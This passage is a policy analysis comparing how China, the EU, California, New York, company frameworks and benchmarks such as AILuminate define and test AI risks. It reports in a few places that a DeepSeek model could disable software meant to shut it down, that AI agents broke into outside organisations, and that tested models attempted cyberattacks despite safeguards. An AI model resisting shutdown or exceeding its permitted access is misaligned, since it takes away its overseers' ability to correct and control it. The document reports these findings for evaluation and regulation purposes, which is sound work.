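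In September, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had also flagged risks involving AI and biology, as well as loss of control. But the framework is guidance and does not add weapons or hacking to the question banks. An AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 also changed little for companies. *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the article is in a chapter about what the state will support and promote.

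Chinese companies have been slow to write frontier frameworks of their own. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that 17 had endorsed voluntary safety commitments. But *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a forum post written after DeepSeek released V3.2, states that no leading Chinese company had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had documented no safety testing before releasing the model's weights. None of the five companies that Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits with fuller frameworks is Chinese.

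A company can still act on a severe risk without a published framework. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, but delayed publishing its weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would lose control over how people modify the model once the weights were public. The delay was a sensible precaution, but without a written threshold, nobody outside the company can tell which test result prompted it or whether the next model will be delayed too.

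### How the list changes the verdict

In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed a simulated attack on a network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or conduct offensive operations. This is a serious failure under an American or British list of harms, but it need not lower the model's score under the Chinese list, because no question bank has to include questions about it.

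The same answer can also pass under one list and fail under another. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. A Western tester would consider this an innocent question and mark a refusal as a fault. China's sample test questions place Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity", so a tester following them could mark a helpful answer as a fault.

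| Behaviour | Under the Chinese standard | Under an American or British evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a cyberattack on request | Not a named risk | Safeguard failure |
| Recommends a Uyghur cultural programme | May count as undermining national unity | Harmless |
| Refuses a politically sensitive question in Chinese | Can count towards the 95% refusal rate | Can count as censorship |

The last row reflects an actual evaluation from November 2025, when CAISI, the American institute, tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking and counted censorship in its Chinese-language answers as a flaw. Training the model to meet China's content rules would have made this result worse. Censorship is a defect for users but not a form of misuse, so it is a separate matter from the hacking results when judging whether a model is dangerous.

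The Kimi K3 evaluation also has limits. The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison measures hacking ability and doesn't show which developer's safeguards are better. They based their overall estimate of K3's ability on a single benchmark. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones.

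Evaluators outside government have found similar problems, though. In October, the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The same month, a Chinese AI-safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The 31 risks do not include hacking or resisting shutdown.

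## Common lists: European and American law, and industry benchmarks

China's content standard applies the same list of risks to every popular chatbot. Europe, California and New York have common lists for AI developers too, but these cover only severe harms. For everyday harms such as fraud and hate speech, the closest Western equivalent is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes shared tests for AI systems.

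### Europe's four named risks

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely through the economy or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, explain how a company can meet these duties. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. Signatories must always assess four risks:

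| Named risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN | Making attacks or accidents with these weapons easier or more damaging |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |

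None of the definitions includes a minimum number of deaths or amount of money. The entry on manipulation is also wider than Google DeepMind's critical level, because it includes people who read the model's output without ever talking to it.

The code is unusually specific about testing. Testers must be at least as good as the expected attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, and they must have access to the version with the fewest protections. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Companies must also test their safeguards against jailbreaks and retraining, and must bring in outside evaluators unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed.

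For each named risk, a company has to define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. OpenAI and Microsoft have published no tiers for manipulation, so their public frameworks don't show what test result either company would consider dangerous. The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, receives each framework unredacted, so the companies may have given it tiers that they didn't publish.

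### The duty to look for other risks

The four named risks are a minimum. Each signatory must also compile a list of other risks that its model might create, analyse them, and decide which are systemic.

Sexualised images of real people show how this could work. Samwald and colleagues include non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples a company must draw on for its initial list, along with discrimination, privacy and public mental health. The company then considers features such as how fast the harm spreads, whether it grows with the number of users and whether anyone can undo it. The images that Grok posted on X would raise serious concern on all three.

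However, a systemic risk must also be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can turn a photograph of someone into a fake nude or write ordinary fraudulent emails, so a company could argue that these risks aren't systemic and exclude them. The condition makes sense in rules for the most advanced models, but the long list of examples may therefore do little about harms that older models can also cause.

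So far the search has added little that the public can see. The documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wrote for regulators cover the four named risks and no other kind of misuse. Microsoft's only addition, advanced autonomy, was on its list before the code existed.

### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers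 are not on the Commission's list.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

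Enforcement has so far concentrated on incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the Commission questioned the two companies about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By late November the Commission was still gathering information. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

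The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the code's drafting had called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit.

An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The duty to look for other risks will be the hardest to check. A regulator can ask to see a company's cyber tests, but it would have to do much of the search itself to find a risk the company overlooked.

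### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

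- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The condition about oversight excludes a good deal of misuse. If a gang used a model to write ransomware, but chose the target hospitals itself and directed every stage of the attack, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition even if a hundred patients died, because people were in charge throughout. The same attack would count if the gang gave an agent a general goal and left it to work alone.

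The law also covers fraud, in the form of theft by false pretences. A billion-dollar scam that a model ran on its own could therefore qualify, but one run by a scam centre whose staff supervised the model probably could not. The list does not include manipulation.

The Act also excludes information that the public can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is in effect a baseline for marginal risk, and a stricter one than some companies use. A developer can't use this exclusion to discount its model's advice on nerve agents on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. This prevents one form of risk creep, at least for information.

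The law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its use of outside assessors. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and the results. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

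The Act doesn't prescribe any test or set any capability threshold, so a company with weak tests can comply if it describes them honestly and carries them out. But a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine is small for firms of this size, so the publicity may matter more.

### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version covered harm to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and removed the prohibition.

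| | European code | California | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size of harm | No number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Same as California |
| Manipulation | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Testing | Detailed rules, including outside evaluators | Company describes and reports its own | Company describes and reports its own |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
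| Status in early December 2026 | Commission can enforce the Act | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. Otherwise, a developer that complies with California's law will have to do little more to comply with New York's.

Congress may still replace both laws. There was no comprehensive federal AI law as of late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* A draft bill by U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes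 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Senate negotiators have gone further with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Either draft could lead to more outside testing than the state laws do.

The federal government already does some testing through CAISI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to new models before and after release. When the Commerce Department renamed the institute in June 2025, it told the staff to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, so federal testers start from much the same short list of risks as the companies.

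### Twelve companies' lists compared

METR's comparison of twelve frontier safety frameworks dates from December 2025, just before the Californian law took effect. The counts below come from METR's table of the threats each company covers.

| Risk | Companies | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | All except Cohere |
| Cyberattack | 11 | All except Naver, counting Cohere's entry on malware |
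| Automated AI research | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | 6 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Manipulation | 2 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

The companies all list biological weapons and hacking as risks, but they set different thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set their biological thresholds at models that help people with a basic technical education. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets its threshold at models that help people with only introductory experience of biology. A model that helped biology graduates but was too difficult for beginners could therefore cross the first three companies' thresholds but not G42's. Google DeepMind's threshold also requires additional expected harm on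 a severe scale.

Nine of the twelve frameworks have capability thresholds. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set none for any risk, and these three include the only two companies that listed discrimination. Listing an everyday harm in these companies' frontier frameworks therefore did not mean that a test result could trigger further safeguards.

The entry for manipulation has changed the most since then. In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include, as Future of Life Institute (2025) notes in a comparison of eight developers. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI had added manipulation to at least one of their documents, most likely because of the European code.

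Meta's behaviour fits this explanation. It did not sign the code, and its revised framework adds loss of control but not manipulation. One company is weak evidence, particularly since Meta has to comply with the AI Act anyway, but all four companies that added manipulation had signed the code's safety chapter.

The code has led these companies to name the risk but has had less effect on their tests. The AI Office will have to decide whether the tests are good enough.

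### AILuminate and everyday harms

Most everyday harms are too small for any of these laws, so a shared benchmark has to do the work. MLCommons released version 1.0 of AILuminate in December 2024. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe its twelve hazard categories in *AILuminate*:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
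- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking, hate, defamation, privacy violations, and intellectual property violations
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialised advice on subjects such as health, law, finance and elections

MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts across these categories. A group of AI models that MLCommons tuned for this task then judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. Developers get a separate set of 12,000 prompts for practice. Keeping the official set hidden makes it harder to train a model on the test.

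The grade depends on how often the system breaks the rules compared with a reference, which MLCommons builds from relatively small models with public weights.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
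| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its answers, or 240 out of 12,000. A system with 100 bad answers would get a "very good", one with 200 a "good" and one with 800 a "poor". A system would need fewer than 12 bad answers to get an "excellent".

Only the top grade is an absolute standard. If MLCommons updated the reference and the new one gave just 60 bad answers, the system with 200 would fall from "good" to "poor" without changing. Like the moving baselines in company frameworks, the standard could also become less strict if the reference models got worse.

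A grade of "good" therefore means that a system is about as safe as some decent, freely available models, not that its remaining failures are acceptable. Two hundred rude remarks about a nationality would count the same towards the overall grade as two hundred explanations of how to poison a relative, although MLCommons also reports a grade for each hazard.

Version 1.0 used single text prompts without jailbreaks, so it could not have detected Grok's images or the failures in long conversations with distressed users that Microsoft's red team looks for. MLCommons has since extended the benchmark to French and Chinese. In October 2025 it released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse systems do with an attack than without one.

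### How much of the list the benchmarks cover

The best-known measurement of coverage predates AILuminate's release. In *AIR-BENCH 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues collected the risks named in 8 government documents from the EU, the United States and China and in 16 policies from 9 AI companies. They sorted these into 314 specific risks within 45 broader categories, then checked how many of the 45 categories appeared in three leading benchmarks.

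| Benchmark | Categories covered | Share, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12 of 45 | 26% |
| HEx-PHI | 23 of 45 | 51% |
| SALAD-Bench | 32 of 45 | 71% |

Combining the three benchmarks did not solve the problem, because 21 of the categories appeared in only one of them or in none. No benchmark covered non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting, unfair market practices, discrimination against protected groups, or automated decisions in areas such as lending and criminal justice. Zeng and colleagues found the last omission particularly worrying because all three jurisdictions already had rules on such decisions.

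HarmBench had the lowest coverage of the three but was the only one with a particular focus on CBRN weapons. A specialised test may be more useful than a broad one with two questions on each subject. The percentages don't measure how well a benchmark tests the categories it includes.

These figures are out of date, because the companies have since rewritten their policies and the European code did not exist when Zeng and colleagues did their count. To fill the gaps, Zeng and colleagues built their own benchmark, with questions on all 314 risks. AILuminate covers several subjects that earlier benchmarks neglected, but judging by its twelve headings, it still does not cover automated decisions about loans or housing.

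*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) sorted about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the European code treats as sources of systemic risk. A large share of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, all of which matter for loss of control.

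Zeng and colleagues found that benchmarks neglected everyday harms with a legal or social side, while Prandi and colleagues found neglect of the rarest and most extreme dangers. Both studies examined public benchmarks, so neither shows what companies test in private. OpenAI, for example, tests for AI self-improvement at every frontier release.

### What developers gain and lose from a common list

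The same harm can be a named risk on one list and absent from the next:

| Harm | European code | California | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds | Named | Covered | Covered |
| Election influence campaign that people direct | Named | Not covered | Partly, through election advice |
| Major cyberattack that people direct | Named | Probably not covered | Hacking requests covered |
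| Email fraud against one person | Not named | Not covered | Covered |
| Sexualised image of a real person | An example to consider | Not covered | Images not tested |

A company that reports under only one of these lists can truthfully say that it has assessed the required risks and still have nothing to report on several rows, which is a good reason to use more than one list. A common list is useful because without one, each company could choose its own rows.

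The strongest argument for AILuminate is that it makes results comparable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests for self-harm use different prompts and definitions of an acceptable answer, so a score of 95% at one company may be worse than 90% at the other. A customer choosing between two chatbots learns more from grades based on the same hidden questions. For severe risks, the main benefit of a common list is that it sets a minimum for every company. The European code makes it harder for a company to save money by ignoring the risk of manipulation while its competitor pays thousands of people to take part in experiments.

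The drawback of common lists is that developers may test mainly for the harms on them, just as a short frontier framework can draw testers away from other harms. Hidden prompts stop a company from memorising the questions, but they don't stop it from concentrating on the twelve listed categories and neglecting others. The regulatory documents that cover exactly four risks suggest that this is already happening, although the companies may have concluded in good faith that no other risk qualifies.

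*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of risk, if current trends continue. Examples of such harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These estimates are rough, and experts who agree to a survey about AI risk may be more worried than most. But even if they are wrong about half of the 18, a list of four omits several serious risks.

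Common lists also leave out new harms until somebody updates them. The EU banned AI tools that undress people in pictures, but the ban took effect eleven months after Grok flooded X with such images. The chairs of the European code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Local harms may take even longer to be added. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a taxonomy built from European, American and Chinese documents probably gives too little weight to risks that matter elsewhere.

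These arguments seem to support treating a common list as a minimum, not doing without one. Most companies did not list manipulation before the code, and the code allows them to test for more than four risks. The duty to look for other risks is the weak point, because outsiders can't see how seriously a company takes it. Signatories already have to compile a list of possible risks before narrowing it down. If they published that longer list, with a reason for each risk they dropped, a fraud investigator or a child-safety charity could challenge an omission before the model's release.

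## What developers' published reports show was tested

The documents that companies publish about their own models give some evidence of what they test in private. Researchers have scored these documents for their coverage of social impacts, the areas that companies promised to red-team, and the steps needed to find new risks. Most of the scores are low, but a company may have tested for harms that its report leaves out.

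### What a missing result can mean

If a system card contains nothing about fraud, the gap may be in red teaming or only in disclosure, because the company may have tested for fraud and kept the results private. Another card might contain a single sentence about red teaming for scams, which is too little to show what the testers tried, what they found, or whether the testing was thorough.

Companies could remove doubt about what they tested by stating which tests they did not run. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) read the material that developers published with 186 models and looked for evaluations of seven social impacts. Their scoring guide had a rule for reports that disclosed the absence of an evaluation, but they found no such reports.

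### Seven social impacts in 186 release reports

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on each impact. A report with no evaluation got 0, and a vague statement that the company checks for a problem got 1. A concrete result without enough information about the method got 2. A report got 3 if it explained the test well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it. Technical details that let a reader estimate financial or environmental costs also earned a point in those categories.

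The averages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Impact | Example | Reports scoring 0 | Average, all reports | Average of reports above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Hate speech, targeted violence | 50% | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Financial cost | Computing and infrastructure | 54% | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| Environmental cost | Energy use, carbon emissions | 59% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance | Worse answers in some languages | 65% | 0.72 | 2.0 |
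| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with a group | 67% | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | Leaks of memorised personal data | 83% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and well-being of the workers | 92% | 0.12 | 1.5 |

The last column helps distinguish reports that omit a topic from those that cover it in little detail. Half of the reports include something on sensitive content, but they average below 2, so many of them lack even a concrete result. Fewer developers report on bias, but those that do give somewhat more detail.

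The study excluded biosecurity and similar subjects by design. Reuel and colleagues reviewed joint evaluations with outside bodies such as UK AISI and METR but left them out because they dealt with risks beyond the study's seven impacts. A low score therefore isn't evidence that a company neglected biological weapons. Of the seven impacts, only sensitive content is close to misuse, and fraud and hacking are not included. The study is still useful here because it covers several of the harms that companies leave out of their frontier frameworks and say they address through other processes.

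Reporting has become less detailed over time. The average score for environmental cost fell from 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025, and the average for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6. Across all seven impacts, the average dropped to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 0.66 in the third. That rise may mean little, because only 11 models came out in the third quarter and different companies release models at different times.

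Meta published detailed bias evaluations with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only mentioned such evaluations vaguely with its most recent release in the study. A lack of methods is an unlikely explanation, since Meta had already run such tests. Its reports do not show whether it stopped testing or stopped publishing the results.

### The gap between developers and outside evaluators

Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources published after the models' release, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 out of 3, and developers' own averaged 0.77. The developers' figure is higher than the averages in the table suggest, probably because it includes material they published later, which tends to be more detailed.

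Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They found outside papers by searching for subjects such as privacy, so a paper was unlikely to score zero on the subject that had brought it into the study. They scored every release report on all seven subjects. Without the zeros, the developers' average at release rises from 0.56 to 1.7. Developers do explain their tests less fully than outsiders do, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures.

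Outside evaluators have a narrow focus too. About half of their 2,719 results for individual models concern sensitive content, which is also the subject developers report most often. None concerns data and moderation labour. They also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models. They can test a released chatbot for hate speech without the company's help, but they can't work out its energy use or what its data workers earn unless the company discloses some figures.

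Developers sometimes publish missing results after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report and published fairness results about a year and a half later, so the absence of published results at release did not prove that it would never run the test. The delay doesn't show whether OpenAI already had the results at release. Customers who chose GPT-3.5 in its first year had to do so without those results.

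### Why developers leave results out

In September and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on AI evaluation. Five worked at for-profit companies and two at non-profit developers. The other three came from universities and civil society, so their comments are not developers' own explanations.

The developers' answers suggest that some tests never happen and that some results stay private. One company employee said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business measures or are required by regulation. Another said that most of the seven subjects lack meaningful tests and that new ones take a great deal of time to design. Both problems would leave harms untested. A non-profit developer also mentioned a shortage of research staff.

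An employee said companies publish nothing about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. The first employee said that bias gets a reasonable amount of attention but is not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This suggests that a company may know more about bias in its models than it reports.

One company interviewee said sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure. Another said OpenAI and Anthropic evaluate it intensively.

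These interviews are better evidence of possible motives than of how common each one is. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and referrals. The answers are anonymous, so nobody can match an explanation to a particular missing result. The interview guide included a question about evaluations that companies had run but not published, but the paper gives no count of the answers. Four companies added harmful manipulation to their documents after the European code named it, which fits the remark about regulation.

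Future counts would be much more informative if system cards stated, for each harm in the company's usage policy, whether the company tested the model for it and whether it is withholding the results. Withholding can be justified, since a detailed account of a successful jailbreak may help attackers, but a company can disclose that it ran a test without publishing the prompts.

### Red teaming promised to the White House

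Coverage is easier to measure when companies have agreed to a list in advance. In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised internal and external red teaming, with significant attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems
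- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave each company a yes or no on whether it had done internal red teaming, whether it had done external red teaming, and whether its red teaming covered the promised areas. The average score was 35%.

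| Red-teaming score | Companies | Credit for covering the promised areas |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes |
| 67% | Google, Meta, Nvidia | No |
| 33% | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI | No |
| 0% | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No |

The 14 companies that failed on coverage differed widely, which the yes-or-no scoring does not show. Google had red-teamed Gemini for a broad range of risks, including CBRN weapons and societal harms, but lost the point because Wang and colleagues found no evidence on tool use and system interaction. Meta and Amazon lacked evidence on tool use and self-copying, and Microsoft lacked it on autonomy and self-copying. Nvidia had a more basic gap, with too little evidence on CBRN weapons and cyber capabilities.

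For four of the largest companies, the stated gaps were in exotic risks, not in bias or discrimination. At least for 2024, this is some evidence against the worry that red teaming neglects everyday harms in favor of catastrophic risks, but it is weak because a brief mention of societal risks may have satisfied the scorers.

The scoring also seems uneven. The published reason for Anthropic's pass mentions red teaming on national security, CBRN, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-copying, the areas where its competitors lost the point. Anthropic had published tests of autonomous replication for Claude 3.5, which Wang and colleagues credit under another heading, so the pass may be right, but the reason given isn't enough to confirm it. Across the study, the two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their decisions.

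Companies also failed for different reasons. Apple described red teaming by people and by programs but did not say which risks it covered, so its report gave too little detail to judge. The researchers found no relevant evidence of coverage for Cohere, which could mean that it did not test or did not publish. Amazon listed several kinds of red teaming of its Nova models without giving the results, and lost a separate point on reporting for that. Of the three, Amazon is the clearest example of testing that took place but that outsiders can't assess.

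Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They acknowledge that a company could have kept its promise without leaving public evidence, because most of the commitments did not require publication. The scores, now two years old, therefore measure what public evidence showed each company had done.

### How frameworks commit companies to look for risks

A release report describes past tests, but a framework should indicate which risks a company will look for next. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 by the research group SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

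One of its four parts covers risk identification. To score well, a company must list the known risks and justify any it leaves out, commit to a process for finding unknown ones (such as open-ended red teaming), and model how each risk could lead to harm. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 25% if it is partly addressed, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary.

| Company | Risk identification score |
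|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% |
| Anthropic | 26% |
| Meta | 23% |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 22% |
| G42 | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 14% |
| Magic | 12% |
| Amazon | 11% |
| Cohere, Microsoft, Naver | 7% |

The median score was 16%. The scores rate written commitments, so they don't measure the share of risks that a typical company tests for. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 47%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but would still fall well short of the standard that the researchers took from older industries.

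No company scored above 10% on searching for unknown risks, or on using red-teaming results to improve its models of how harm could happen. If a red team discovered a new kind of scam, for example, these frameworks would not require the company to estimate how much damage the scam could do. Companies did better on covering known risks, where OpenAI scored 63%, partly because it divides autonomy into several risks, and Google DeepMind scored 43%. But only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four domains that the researchers suggested, including manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped, so another assessor could reasonably have ranked Google DeepMind first.

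Because the researchers scored only the frameworks, they may have underrated companies that do more than they promise and overrated those that do less. Microsoft came joint last, although its red team looks for new kinds of harm. xAI scored above the median but released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers acknowledge both problems and disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. Some of the frameworks they scored, including Anthropic's, are out of date.

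The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index draws on a wider range of evidence, including system cards and safety research, and has also concluded that companies test a narrow range of risks. Unlike *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it rates Google DeepMind above Meta. But the index also depends heavily on what companies disclose, so it can't fully distinguish narrow testing from narrow reporting.

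### The same companies on three lists

A company can do well in one of these studies and badly in another:

| Company | Detail on social impacts (0 to 3) | White House red-teaming score | Risk identification in framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 67% | 22% |
| Meta | 1.18 | 67% | 23% |
| Cohere | 1.00 | 33% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 100% | 32% |
| Microsoft | 0.70 | 33% | 7% |
| Amazon | 0.57 | 33% | 11% |
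| Anthropic | 0.51 | 100% | 26% |
| NVIDIA | 0.07 | 67% | 14% |
| xAI | 0.00 | Did not sign | 22% |

Anthropic is joint first on red teaming and second on risk identification, but seventh of the nine on social impacts. Its low total on social impacts comes mostly from privacy, costs and labour. It averaged 1.33 on sensitive content, well above the 0.91 for all reports, so the detailed scores do not support the conclusion that it concentrates on catastrophes and neglects everything else. xAI fits that description better, since none of its three release reports in the study contained an evaluation of any of the seven impacts.

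The three studies cover different periods, so small differences between columns mean little. Fraud is one of the most common misuses of AI, but none of the studies lists it as a separate risk, so there is no published measure of how many developers test for it.

### Whether models are weaker where developers look less

If a low ranking leads a company to neglect a harm, its models might be easier to misuse for that harm. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu et al., 2026) analysed more than 80,000 harmful outputs from 23 models. It found that every model could produce harmful content in all 15 of its categories, but that models differed in which categories their outputs were worst. The paper did not compare these differences with developers' rankings, so its main findings don't show whether models are weaker on the harms that developers rank low.

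Even if such a comparison found that models did worse on fraud than on biological weapons, the ranking might not be the cause. A fraudulent email is ordinary persuasive writing, which any capable model can produce, while useful advice on a pathogen takes rare knowledge. Fraud is also harder to refuse without blocking legitimate requests, because a bank training its staff may ask for the same email as a criminal. A company might therefore test these requests thoroughly and still choose to allow more of them. The scoring could also create a difference, if graders recognise a dangerous scam more easily than a dangerous laboratory protocol.

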